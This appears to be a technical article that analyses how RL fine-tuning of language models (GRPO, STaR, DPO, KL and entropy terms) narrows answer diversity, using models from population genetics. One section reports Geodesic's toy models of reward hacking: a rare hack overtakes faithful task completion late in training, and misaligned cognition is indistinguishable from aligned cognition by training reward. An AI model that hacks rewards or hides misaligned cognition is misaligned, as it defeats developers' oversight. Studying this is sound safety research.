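Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of correct and incorrect modes by splitting the policy into three parts. Let w be the total probability of all wrong modes. Let y(i) be the share of correct mode i within the correct probability, and v(j) the share of wrong mode j within the wrong probability. For rewards of 1 and 0, the plain policy gradient and GRPO both give:

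dy(i)/dt = k y(i) [y(i) − Σ y(n)²]

dv(j)/dt = −k v(j) [v(j) − Σ v(n)²]

dw/dt = −k w (1 − w) [Σ y(n)² + Σ v(n)²]

The factor k determines how fast the change happens. It equals the step size times w(1 − w) for the plain rule, and the step size times √(w(1 − w)) for GRPO.

In the equation for y, the sum of squares is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers use the same mode. A mode gains share among the correct answers only if its share is above this sum. For the quadratic x² − 5x + 6 = 0, factoring has 60% of the policy's probability on correct answers, the formula 30% and completing the square 10%. The sum of squares is 0.46, so only factoring gains share. As factoring gains share, the sum rises, and no other method can catch up.

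Rad and colleagues point out that this is the replicator equation for a coordination game, in which each strategy's payoff is the share of players already using it. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is similar, since the best choice is whatever most others do. If one correct mode starts ahead of the others, it eventually takes all the probability, so Rad and colleagues describe GRPO as winner-take-all.

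The equation for v has the opposite sign. Common errors appear in more samples and so are pushed down more, which brings the probabilities of the wrong modes closer together. In the quadratic example, the sign error starts out twice as likely as the slip. By the time total errors have fallen from 60% to 1%, the sign error makes up 52% of the remaining errors and the slip 48%. Meanwhile, factoring has reached 95% of all probability, the formula has 3.3% and completing the square has 0.7%. The effective number of correct modes has fallen from 2.45 to 1.2.

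Errors disappear more slowly when they are spread over many modes, because the sum of squares for the wrong modes in the equation for w is then small. This gives the correct modes more time to compete. If the 50% wrong probability in the worked example were split equally among ten errors, A would have 97% and B 2% by the time total errors reached 1%, compared with 82% and 17% when there was a single wrong answer.

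These equations assume a perfect grader. For a grader that makes mistakes, Rad and colleagues multiply the pace of training by the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and they adjust the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. As long as that difference is positive, a less accurate grader changes the speed of training but not its direction. If the difference is negative, all three equations reverse direction, so probability concentrates among the wrong answers and evens out among the correct ones.

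### Two papers that disagree about GRPO

In January 2026, the same month that Rad and colleagues published their analysis, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* reached the opposite conclusion about GRPO. Its "Diversity Decay Theorem", which covers three training methods, predicts that under GRPO the proportions of the correct answers stay constant, apart from random changes due to sampling.

The paper gives each output a score, uses the scores as fitnesses in the replicator equation, and tracks the log-ratio of two correct outputs' probabilities. This log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two outputs' scores. GRPO's score for a correct output depends on the group size and the policy's current accuracy, but it is the same for every correct output, so the log-ratio stays constant.

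The two papers treat the rewards the same way but assume different geometries. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* uses GRPO's advantages directly as fitnesses, which amounts to assuming the natural policy gradient, while Rad and colleagues assume the plain policy gradient.

This is hard to see because both papers use the Shahshahani metric, and Rad and colleagues describe the competition among correct modes as natural-gradient ascent. But that ascent maximizes half the sum of the squared shares, which measures concentration, rather than the average reward.

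For a policy with one logit per answer, Rad and colleagues describe GRPO better, because developers train with gradients taken in the model's parameters and nothing in GRPO's objective converts them into natural gradients. The neutral result is correct for multiplicative weights, as the simulations in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* show. They use twelve possible outputs, eight of which are correct and fall into three strategies. The version labeled as theory uses multiplicative weights, with a score of 1 for every correct output and 0 for every wrong one.

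The paper also simulates GRPO with gradient steps on logits and reports that the steps are small and nearly neutral. This is weak evidence for neutrality, because the plain rule also produces very small steps once few errors remain.

### The predictions for STaR and DPO

The theorem also covers STaR and DPO. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model to imitate its own solutions that reached the right answer. The theorem predicts that the most common correct answer takes over, because it appears most often in the training solutions. For two correct answers A and B, log[p(A)/p(B)] changes at the rate [p(A) − p(B)]/a, where a is the policy's accuracy.

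Sampling frequency has the same effect here as in the plain policy gradient. Imitating correct samples by ordinary gradient steps changes the logit of a correct output by p(i)/a − p(i) on average, and that of a wrong output by −p(i). Both equal the plain policy gradient divided by the accuracy a. With gradient steps on logits, STaR and GRPO therefore follow the same path at different speeds. The theorem treats them differently because its STaR score includes the sampling frequency and its GRPO score leaves it out.

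Late in training, STaR also collapses less than the theorem predicts. When every answer is correct, the model imitates an unfiltered sample of its own outputs, so the average update is zero. But the theorem's formula would still favor the more common answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. The theorem predicts that under DPO, correct answers become equally likely. In the paper's model of DPO, a correct answer's score falls as its probability rises, so training favors rarer correct answers. With one choice of the constants, the score is 0.25/(0.25 + p), where p is the answer's probability. If A has a probability of 30% and B has 20%, their scores are 0.45 and 0.56, so the ratio of A's probability to B's shrinks toward 1.

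This prediction assumes that all correct answers are about equally well represented in the preference data, because the score doesn't account for how often an answer appears there. The predicted equality is also between outputs rather than methods, so a method that can be worded in a hundred ways would receive a hundred times the probability of a method with only one wording. According to the paper, this pushes probability toward longer outputs.

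The table gives the rate at which ln[p(A)/p(B)] changes in each analysis. The starting values are for the worked example (a = 0.5) with a step size of 1.

| Analysis | Rate of change | Value at the start | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | [p(A) − p(B)] (1 − a) | +0.05 | A gains on B |
| GRPO in Rad and colleagues | [p(A) − p(B)] √((1 − a)/a) | +0.10 | A gains on B |
| GRPO in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* | 0 | 0 | Ratio unchanged |
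| STaR in the same paper | [p(A) − p(B)] / a | +0.20 | A gains on B |
| STaR by gradient steps on logits | [p(A) − p(B)] (1 − a)/a | +0.10 | A gains on B |
| DPO in the same paper | score of A − score of B | −0.10 | Ratio approaches 1 |

### Differences that the reward ignores

Two answers can earn the same reward and still differ in ways that matter to people. Geodesic apply the plain policy gradient to a model with three patterns of internal reasoning, which they call cognition. Ineffective cognition usually fails the task. Aligned and misaligned cognition succeed equally often during training but behave differently in situations that training doesn't cover.

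A softmax function turns a set of logits into a weight for each pattern. Since the reward depends only on success, the two effective patterns compete in the same way as A and B, and whichever is more common at the start becomes dominant. Geodesic ran the model from three different starting mixtures of aligned and misaligned cognition. Success on the training task rose identically in all three runs, so watching the training reward would not have distinguished them. Only the run that began with more aligned than misaligned cognition produced good behavior in the new situations.

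### When the commoner answer earns less

Rewards are often close without being equal, and then the frequency of an answer and its quality can pull in different directions. The natural policy gradient always shifts the ratio toward the better answer. Under the plain rule, an answer A with a lower reward gains on a better answer B for as long as:

p(A) [r(A) − r_mean] > p(B) [r(B) − r_mean]

If A is much more common than B, it can satisfy this inequality for a long time. A's advantage is smaller, but the plain rule multiplies it by a larger probability. The inequality must eventually fail, because as A's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches r(A), so A's advantage shrinks to zero while B's stays positive.

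Geodesic illustrate this with a model that can either complete a task faithfully or get the reward without doing the task, which is called a hack. Faithful attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, so their average reward is 0.8. The hack always works, so its reward is 1. If the two start equally likely, the policy moves toward the hack, but if the hack starts rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first and switches to the hack later.

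The delay can be long. Suppose the policy fails 90% of the time, completes the task faithfully 9% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. In a numerical integration of the plain rule, the faithful solution reaches 90% after about 18 units of time. Its probability relative to the hack keeps rising until about time 500, when it is more than 300 times as likely. The policy then appears settled for most of the time until the hack takes over. The hack rises from 10% to 50% within about 33 units and overtakes the faithful solution at around time 1,800.

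The faithful solution starts with nine times the hack's probability, but under the natural policy gradient the hack gains on it from the beginning and overtakes it at time 11. The faithful solution's probability never exceeds about 69%.

The hack eventually wins under both rules, but if a developer stops training after 100 units, the plain rule gives a policy that is almost always faithful, while the natural rule gives one that almost always hacks. A low starting probability therefore delays the hack much longer under the plain rule.

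Geodesic cautions that the exact behavior depends on using a softmax with one logit per action, and that a toy model with three actions and one task doesn't prove that language models behave this way. In a language model, a rare hack may also share parameters with common behavior, so training on the common behavior could raise the hack's probability much sooner.

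## Finite samples as genetic drift

If each update averaged exactly over all possible outputs, two correct answers that start out equally likely would stay equally likely. In practice, each update uses a small group of sampled outputs, and a group of eight usually contains more of one answer than the other. The update then favors whichever answer appeared more often, although neither is better. Biologists call this kind of random change genetic drift, and they have a simple model of how fast it removes variety.

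### The Wright-Fisher model

Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed the Wright–Fisher model around 1930. Every generation has N members, and each member copies the type of a parent chosen uniformly at random from the previous generation, so no type has an advantage. If a type's current share is p, its share in the next generation has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. When ten members are split evenly between two types, the next generation has about a 25% chance of splitting evenly again.

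One measure of variation is the probability that two random draws from the population differ in type, 1 − Σ p(i)². Two draws from the new generation pick the same member with probability 1/N. Otherwise they pick two members whose types were drawn independently from the old shares, so they differ with the same probability as two draws from the old generation. On average, variation is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation.

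Eventually one type reaches fixation, meaning it holds the whole population. Each type's average share never changes, and its final share is either one or zero, so its probability of fixation equals its initial share. If three methods start with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, those are also their chances of being the only one left. When two types start with equal shares in a large population, fixation takes about 1.39 N generations on average.

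### A learning rule with the same drift

The simplest comparable learning rule moves the policy a fraction eta of the way toward the sampled frequencies:

p_new(i) = (1 − eta) p(i) + eta f(i)

Here f(i) is the fraction of the G sampled outputs that belong to mode i. If every sampled output is equally good, the change in p(i) has mean zero and variance eta² p(i)[1 − p(i)]/G. Each step then multiplies the variation by 1 − eta²/G on average, so the rule's effective population size, corresponding to N, is G/eta². With eta = 0.1 and G = 8, this size is 800, and half the variation is gone after about 555 steps. If eta is 1, the rule is exactly the Wright-Fisher model with N = G.

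Computer scientists know this rule as population-based incremental learning. It is an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which samples candidate solutions from a distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution toward the best ones. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, studied a neutral bit, a position in the candidate solution where 0 and 1 are equally good. They proved that the expected time for the probability of sampling a 1 there to drift close to 0 or 1 is on the order of G/eta², where G counts only the samples selected for the update.

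They also found that the losing value's probability eventually falls so low, on the order of eta/G, that the algorithm never samples it again. In the example, eta/G is 1.25%. Each step without a sample multiplies the probability by 0.9. If a value at 1.25% keeps being missed, its expected sample counts over all later steps add up to only one, so its chance of never appearing again is about 37%.

A step size that shrinks over time can stop drift before fixation. Lochab and colleagues compare training to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color. As the urn fills, each draw changes the colors' shares less. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colors, the shares settle at a random mixture, and on average two-thirds of the initial variation is never lost. The comparison therefore fits a shrinking step size better than a constant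 one, which lets drift continue until fixation.

Whether drift does harm depends on the purpose. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) notes that drift can hurt performance but doesn't always. On a standard test problem, one estimation-of-distribution algorithm was fast with strong drift and with little drift, but not in between. *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (2024) considers deliberately accepting drift so that the algorithm moves fast and corrects its mistakes later. Both papers judge drift by how quickly an algorithm finds a good solution. That measure doesn't include the loss of equally good alternatives, which is the main concern for a language model's answers.

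### Why softmax updates slow drift near the edges

A language model's training changes logits rather than moving probabilities directly toward sampled frequencies. The effect is easiest to see with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that multiplies each sampled output's push by its reward. Suppose only two answers remain, A and B, both with a reward of 1, and the method subtracts no average reward. If A has probability p and makes up a fraction f of the group, one step of size eta changes the log-ratio of A to B by 2 eta (f − p). For small steps, A's probability changes by about:

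2 eta p(1 − p)(f − p)

The factor p(1 − p) comes from the softmax derivative and is small when either answer is rare. The table compares the typical random change (one standard deviation) under the two rules, again with eta = 0.1 and G = 8.

| Probability of A | Moving toward sampled frequencies | REINFORCE on logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.19 percentage points |
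| 1% | 0.35 percentage points | 0.007 percentage points |

When A has a probability of 1%, a typical change is about a third of that probability under the first rule and less than a hundredth of it under the second. Rare modes therefore shrink slowly under the second rule, but they also recover slowly, so a mode that has become rare tends to stay rare for a long time.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* describes GRPO with an equation of the Wright-Fisher type, in which the noise has variance p(i)[1 − p(i)] divided by the batch size. This matches the noise of the rule that moves probabilities toward sampled frequencies. Gradient steps on logits damp the noise further, and the equation leaves this out, so it overstates how quickly rare modes disappear.

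### When every answer earns the same reward

Another limit on drift applies to GRPO but not to REINFORCE. Groups with identical rewards have no effect under GRPO, so drift among correct answers occurs only through groups that also contain errors. At 50% accuracy, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical rewards. At 99% accuracy, 92% of these groups are entirely correct, and at 99.9% accuracy, 99% are. Once the policy always solves a prompt, that prompt causes no further drift.

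This protection is incomplete in a language model because the same parameters determine its answers to every prompt. Updates from harder prompts can still change the mix of methods the model uses on a prompt it always solves, and some of that change will be noise.

Rad and colleagues find that if a grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts. Most groups still contain both accepted and rejected answers, so the updates continue, but on average they don't favor correct answers.

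### The sampling threshold for rare modes

A mode with probability p is absent from a group of G independent samples with probability (1 − p)^G. A mode with a probability of 1% is absent from about 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 300 samples.

Lochab and colleagues place a sampling threshold at a probability of around 1/G, where G is the group size. A correct answer far below it rarely appears, receives almost no gradient, and in their account can't recover. This fairly describes what usually happens in a single run, but missing most groups does not by itself bias training against a mode. GRPO averages over the group, so one appearance in a group of eight counts eight times as much as one in a group of 64 if the advantages are equal. Under the plain policy gradient, the average push a mode receives is the same for every group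 size, but smaller groups make the individual pushes rarer and larger.

An unsampled answer can still gain probability. Its logit stays the same, so its probability depends on how the other logits change. In the eight-sample step on the quadratic equation, completing the square rose from 4.0% to 4.1% because the common errors lost so much probability. Once the common answers are mostly correct, unsampled answers tend to lose probability.

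The threshold matters more when training uses each prompt only a few times. Lochab and colleagues trained one of their language models with two passes over 10,000 problems, drawing eight outputs per problem on each pass. A method with a 1% probability on a particular problem had an 85% chance of never appearing among that problem's 16 outputs. Whether the method became more or less likely then depended almost entirely on what the model learned from other problems.

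This also changes the effective population size. Each update in that run used 64 problems, or 512 outputs, and the whole run had about 310 updates. If a method becomes more or less common across all the problems together, the relevant G is closer to 512 than to eight, and drift is much slower. If each problem has its own set of methods, two visits to each problem are too few for the Wright-Fisher calculation to describe much. The single-prompt model is most useful for showing which quantities matter, and it can't predict how long drift will take in a language model.

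### A theorem on collapse to one answer

Sampling noise also interacts with the deterministic amplification of common answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the two together in a multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Several good arms always pay 1 and one bad arm always pays 0. The policy is a softmax with one logit per arm, trained without a KL penalty. The paper's theorem states that if the step size is small enough, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge with probability 1 to a policy that puts all its probability on a single good arm. This convergence is in the limit of endless training, and the theorem gives no rate.

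The proof has a gap. One lemma requires that, on average, each step lowers the ratio of every other arm's probability to the leading arm's. Suppose two good arms are tied and the bad arm has almost disappeared. With one sample and a step size of 0.1, REINFORCE multiplies the ratio of the good arms' probabilities by 1.105 or 0.905, with equal chances. The average of these factors is 1.005, so the ratio rises slightly on average. GRPO has the same problem when two arms are tied.

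For GRPO, the conclusion is still plausible. Noise and amplification both come from groups that contain an error, and once one arm has a clear lead, the amplification outweighs the noise. But errors become rarer as training continues, so the total number of such groups grows only in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Complete collapse could therefore take far longer than any real run.

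The theorem is less secure for REINFORCE. Dang and colleagues use a version that doesn't subtract the average reward, so the policy keeps moving even when every sample is correct. If the bad arm were gone completely, the log-ratio of two good arms would change by zero on average, in steps of bounded size. Such a process doesn't move off permanently in one direction, so one arm could dominate for very long periods, but the other would eventually overtake it. This argument doesn't refute the theorem, because the bad arm never disappears completely and it gives the leader a small additional advantage, but it does mean that permanent collapse under REINFORCE needs a different proof.

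### An arbitrary winner from an even start

Lochab and colleagues tested collapse under GRPO in a simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained a softmax policy for 300 steps and repeated each setting with five random seeds. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, one of them came to dominate in each run. The first output dominated in three runs and each of the other two in one.

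They also tried uneven starts. When the correct outputs began in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the initially most common one won all five runs, and the entropy among correct answers ended at 32% of its maximum. When the ratio was 4 to 2 to 1, the initially most common output again won every run, and the entropy ended at 16% of its maximum.

The even start is the most informative case because the three outputs would have stayed equal with exact averages, so sampling noise must have broken the tie. However, the speed of the collapse doesn't measure drift, because amplification takes over as soon as one output is ahead. Five runs are too few to show that the three outputs had equal chances, though they should have, since the setup is symmetric.

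When two correct answers start with nearly equal probabilities, noise can reverse the leader's advantage before amplification makes it secure. Suppose A has a probability of 26%, B has 24% and a wrong answer has 50%, with groups of eight and a step size of 0.1. At first, GRPO's average update raises the log-ratio of A to B by about 0.002 per step, while the random part of the update has a standard deviation of about 0.025. A rough calculation that treats the noise as normally distributed gives B about a one-in-five chance of ending up ahead. If the starting ratio were 1.5 to 1.2, as between the two most common outputs in the second simulation, that chance would be below 1%.

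Noise therefore matters mainly at the beginning, when it helps determine which answer gets amplified. This differs from neutral drift in the Wright-Fisher model, where a type with 90% of the population has no more tendency to grow than one with 10%.

### What larger groups can and cannot do

At a fixed step size, a larger group makes each update less noisy. In the example with A at 26% and B at 24%, raising the group size from eight to 64 reduces B's chance of winning from about one in five to below 1%. Larger groups don't preserve both answers, because the deterministic amplification remains. The answer that starts out more common becomes almost certain to win.

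*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* compares batch sizes in its simulation with twelve outputs. It counts a run as fixed once one output has at least 75% of the probability and that output's strategy has at least 90%. The median time to fixation was about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but no run with batches of 64 reached fixation within the 5,000 steps simulated. Slower fixation with larger batches agrees with the theory, but the test is weak. If the time grows in proportion to the batch size, batches of 64 would need about 19,000 steps, so the runs were too short to check the relationship.

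It is also unclear what drove fixation in these runs. Sampling can't change the relative proportions of correct outputs in the paper's multiplicative-weights version of GRPO, and the paper's version with gradient steps on logits combines sampling noise with amplification.

Larger groups cost more outputs per step. For the rule that moves toward sampled frequencies, the total amount of drift over T steps depends on T eta²/G. If we write L for the total movement T eta, and S for the total number of sampled outputs T G, this is equal to:

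L²/S

So for a given amount of learning and a given number of outputs, group size doesn't affect drift. Eight steps with groups of eight produce the same drift as one step with a group of 64, if each of the eight steps is one-eighth as large. A smaller step size is therefore an alternative to a larger group when the only aim is to reduce drift.

GRPO is an exception because it compares answers within a group. On a prompt with 99% accuracy, 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one error, compared with 8% of groups of eight. After allowing for the size of the advantages, the average update is about 2.6 times as strong with the larger groups. The stronger update helps remove the remaining errors, but it also strengthens the amplification among correct answers on prompts the model has nearly mastered. Larger groups can therefore speed up the loss of alternative correct answers on easy prompts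 while making that loss less random.

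## Mutation, entropy bonuses and KL penalties compared

Selection and drift both remove variety and cannot bring back a type that has vanished, but mutation can. Developers of language models have two tools with a similar purpose: an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, and a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. With the same coefficient, a losing output's share under mutation can differ a thousandfold from its share under an entropy bonus.

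### Selection with mutation

Adding a constant flow of new types to the replicator equation gives the selection-mutation equation:

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [r(i) − r_mean] + mu [u(i) − p(i)]

Mutation replaces a fraction mu of the population per unit of time with new members whose types are drawn from a fixed distribution u. Hwang and Hwang credit the equation to a 1985 paper by the mathematician Josef Hofbauer.

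Suppose there are two types, the loser's reward is lower by s, and every new mutant is a loser. The loser's share x then follows:

dx/dt = −s x(1 − x) + mu (1 − x) = (1 − x)(mu − s x)

The share rises when it is below mu/s and falls when it is above, so it settles at mu/s. Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance, and it explains why harmful gene variants persist. A variant that lowers fitness by 10% and arises by mutation once in 100,000 copies stays at a share of about 0.01%. If mu is greater than s, the loser takes over the whole population.

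If mutation instead produces both types equally often, the loser's share is close to mu/(2s). With rewards of 1 and 0 and mu = 0.1, the exact share is 4.8%.

### The mutation term as a KL penalty

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, the reverse KL or KL(p, p_ref), averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward KL, KL(p_ref, p), averages over the reference model's outputs. Mutation corresponds to the forward KL, with u as the reference.

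To see this, take the natural policy gradient of −mu KL(u, p). For any objective, the natural gradient changes p(i) at a rate equal to p(i) times the difference between the objective's derivative with respect to p(i) and the policy's average of all such derivatives. The only part of −mu KL(u, p) that depends on the policy is mu Σ u(j) ln p(j). Its derivative with respect to p(i) is mu u(i)/p(i), and the average of these derivatives is mu Σ u(j), which is just mu. The rate of change is therefore:

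p(i) [mu u(i)/p(i) − mu] = mu [u(i) − p(i)]

This is exactly the mutation term. Hwang and Hwang prove the same result and add that, under the plain policy gradient, the penalty moves the logits rather than the probabilities by mu [u(i) − p(i)], so a rare output recovers much more slowly. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, if the output with reward 0 has fallen to 0.001%, it takes about 0.2 units of time to return to 1% under the natural rule and about 70 under the plain one. Both rules stop at the same place because their gradients are zero for the same policies.

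### Where each policy settles

At an equilibrium in which every output has some probability, all outputs must have the same fitness. An entropy bonus with weight tau adds −tau ln p(i) to the fitness of output i, apart from a constant. Setting r(i) − tau ln p(i) equal for all outputs gives:

p(i) = exp(r(i)/tau) / Σ exp(r(j)/tau)

With the usual reverse KL penalty, the quantity that must be equal is r(i) − beta ln(p(i)/p_ref(i)), so p(i) is proportional to p_ref(i) exp(r(i)/beta). With mutation, it is r(i) + mu u(i)/p(i). If L is the common value, then:

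p(i) = mu u(i) / (L − r(i))

L is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a forward KL penalty, with the reference model in place of u.

The table compares the terms for two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0 and a coefficient of 0.1. The last column assumes a reference model that gives the output with reward 0 a probability of 90%.

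| Term | Ratio of two equally good outputs | Loser's share, even reference | Loser's share, reference at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mutation | 1 to 1 | 4.8% | no reference model |
| Entropy bonus | 1 to 1 | 0.005% | no reference model |
| Forward KL penalty | as in the reference | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Reverse KL penalty | as in the reference | 0.005% | 0.04% |

A losing output persists only if the added term makes up for its lower reward. The mutation term equals mu u(i)/p(i), so it doubles each time the output's probability halves. The entropy term grows by only 0.69 tau with each halving. With a tau of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the losing output has to become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times rarer than the winning one before the entropy term makes up for the gap.

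The difference in the loser's share between uniform mutation and the entropy bonus depends heavily on the coefficient. At 0.5, the loser keeps 19% under mutation and 12% under the entropy bonus. At 0.01, it keeps 0.5% under mutation and a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ under the entropy bonus.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-penalized optimum gives every output nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse to a few outputs. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because an output with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ will never be sampled in practice.

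*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, more accurately, that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward and that a KL penalty only opposes it, so the penalty needs careful tuning. Tuning is hard because the outputs' relative probabilities depend exponentially on the reward gap divided by beta. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, beta must be between about 0.05 and 0.25 for the worse one to end up with 10% to 40% of their combined probability. For a reward gap of 1, beta must be ten times as large, so no single value suits both gaps.

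### What samples can and cannot restore

These equilibria assume exact averages over all outputs. When training uses samples instead, a developer typically adds −tau ln p(i) to the reward of each sampled output. With a tau of 0.1, an output with a probability of one in a million has a bonus of 1.38, which more than makes up for a reward gap of 1. But the output receives the bonus only when it is sampled, and there is a 99% chance that it won't appear in 10,000 samples. If all eight outputs in a group are identical, their bonuses are also identical, and subtracting the group's mean leaves no update.

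The entropy bonus can also apply to individual tokens, because training software can calculate the entropy of the next token exactly at each position a sample reaches. This raises the probability of rare tokens at those positions but does nothing at positions that no sample reached.

A forward KL penalty avoids the problem if the samples come from the reference model. The policy then trains to imitate these samples, and a method it has abandoned still appears among them as often as the reference model uses it. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026) uses a penalty of this general kind, computing divergences from samples of the initial policy. The penalty improved both pass@1 and pass@k in experiments on mathematics and on writing database queries. That fits the theory, although pass@k is only indirect evidence of variety.

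GRPO's usual KL penalty is closer to mutation than it appears from its formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training software estimates the reverse KL. For each sampled token, GRPO computes R − 1 − ln R, where R is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The average of this quantity is the reverse KL, but its gradient is biased because the software differentiates the estimate without accounting for how the policy affects which tokens are sampled.

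The software weights each sampled output by p_ref(i)/p(i), and sampling contributes a factor of p(i), which cancels the denominator. In the toy policy with one logit per output, the remaining average push on the logit of output i is therefore beta [p_ref(i) − p(i)], which is the mutation term with the reference model as u. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

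This accidental mutation is correct only on average, because the samples still come from the policy. An output with a probability of 1% under the reference model and one in a million under the policy has a weight of 10,000 but appears once in a million samples, so in most runs the mutation would never increase its probability.

Shah and colleagues also trained two language models on mathematics problems with different versions of the penalty. GRPO's version, which has a biased gradient, was stable, but a version with an unbiased gradient gave higher accuracy on mathematics and on questions from other subjects. They didn't measure variety, so we don't know whether GRPO's version preserves more methods.

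### The error threshold

Mutation has a cost, because it also produces inferior types. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that too much of it can eliminate the best type entirely. Eigen's theory, later known as quasispecies theory, describes molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors. Suppose one "master" sequence copies itself g times as fast as every other sequence, and a fraction Q of its copies are free of errors. If we ignore the rare mutations that recreate the master, its share x follows:

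dx/dt = x [gQ − (g x + 1 − x)]

The part in round brackets is the population's average growth rate. If gQ is greater than 1, the master's share settles at (gQ − 1)/(g − 1). Otherwise the master dies out, even though it still copies itself faster than any other sequence. Eigen called the limit gQ = 1 the error threshold.

For a sequence of N letters that each have a chance e of being miscopied, Q is (1 − e)^N, and the threshold error rate is about ln(g)/N. If the master has 100 letters and copies itself ten times as fast as the rest, it makes up 30% of the population at an error rate of 1% and 3.6% at 2%. Above 2.3%, it disappears, leaving a changing mix of mutants.

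An entropy bonus has a similar limit. Suppose K right outputs earn a reward of 1 and M wrong ones earn 0. At the equilibrium, each right output is exp(1/tau) times as likely as each wrong one, so the odds of a right answer are:

(K/M) exp(1/tau)

Correct and wrong outputs have equal total probability when exp(1/tau) equals M/K, so wrong outputs have most of the probability once tau exceeds 1/ln(M/K). Hwang and Hwang derive the equilibrium for the special case of a single rewarded answer.

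With a million wrong outputs for each right one, the threshold tau is 0.072. Wrong outputs have 0.2% of the probability at a tau of 0.05, 5% at 0.06, 79% at 0.08 and 98% at 0.1. Their share rises steeply but smoothly, whereas Eigen's master sequence disappears at a definite point. At a tau of 0.1, each right output is still 22,000 times as likely as any single wrong one, but wrong outputs have most of the probability because there are a million times as many of them.

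The number of wrong outputs matters far less under uniform mutation. Together they receive at most about a fraction mu of the probability, or 10% for a mu of 0.1, no matter how many there are. The entropy bonus therefore leaves far fewer errors than mutation when there is one wrong output, but far more when there are a million. A language model can produce an enormous number of wrong texts. If only one possible text in 10⁹⁰ were right, the threshold for tau would be about 0.005.

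A reverse KL penalty is milder if the reference model is good. The odds of a right answer then depend on the reference model's accuracy, a_ref, instead of the number of outputs:

[a_ref / (1 − a_ref)] exp(1/beta)

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference is uniform over all possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish. A pretrained reference model has already ruled out most gibberish. If it is right just 1% of the time, the threshold for beta, above which wrong answers get most of the probability, is 0.22, and a beta of 0.1 leaves them only 0.4%. If it is right more than half the time, no beta can put most of the probability on wrong answers. The protection is weaker on harder problems, and where the reference model is right once in a million attempts, the threshold is again 0.072.

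### What the KL optimum does to several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether a policy that solved the KL-penalized problem perfectly would be diverse. They use the ratio between two outputs at the optimum:

p(A)/p(B) = [p_ref(A)/p_ref(B)] exp([r(A) − r(B)]/beta)

If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of beta. Weakening the penalty therefore does not make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one. The forward KL penalty gives the same result.

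If the rewards differ, the exponential magnifies the difference. With a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the worse one if the reference model gives them equal probability. An entropy bonus has the same problem. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, a gap of 0.1 may be only that model's error.

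Between these cases, beta determines whether the policy favors a common answer or a higher-reward one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated policy with two good modes. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that they tie when beta equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, which is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the policy favored the more common mode at a beta of 0.15 and the higher-reward mode at 0.10.

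They also argue that a policy flexible enough to match its target can have one mode or several under either a reverse or a forward KL penalty. This contradicts the usual intuition that a reverse KL makes a policy pick one mode while a forward KL makes it cover them all. That intuition holds when the policy is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks.

Their title claims that the method is designed to collapse, which is a fair description of what happens with small reward gaps and a small beta. With equal rewards it is less apt. For the three ways of solving the quadratic, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions of 60, 30 and 10. The penalty fails to correct an uneven start, but it doesn't concentrate the answers any further. (GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum.)

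Combining a KL penalty of weight beta with an entropy bonus of weight tau gives a partial correction. The combined formula raises each reference probability to the power beta/(beta + tau). If the two weights are equal and two answers have equal rewards, a ratio of 9 to 1 in the reference model becomes 3 to 1. The entropy bonus still has an error threshold, because it also flattens the probabilities of wrong answers.

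### A weak penalty against amplification

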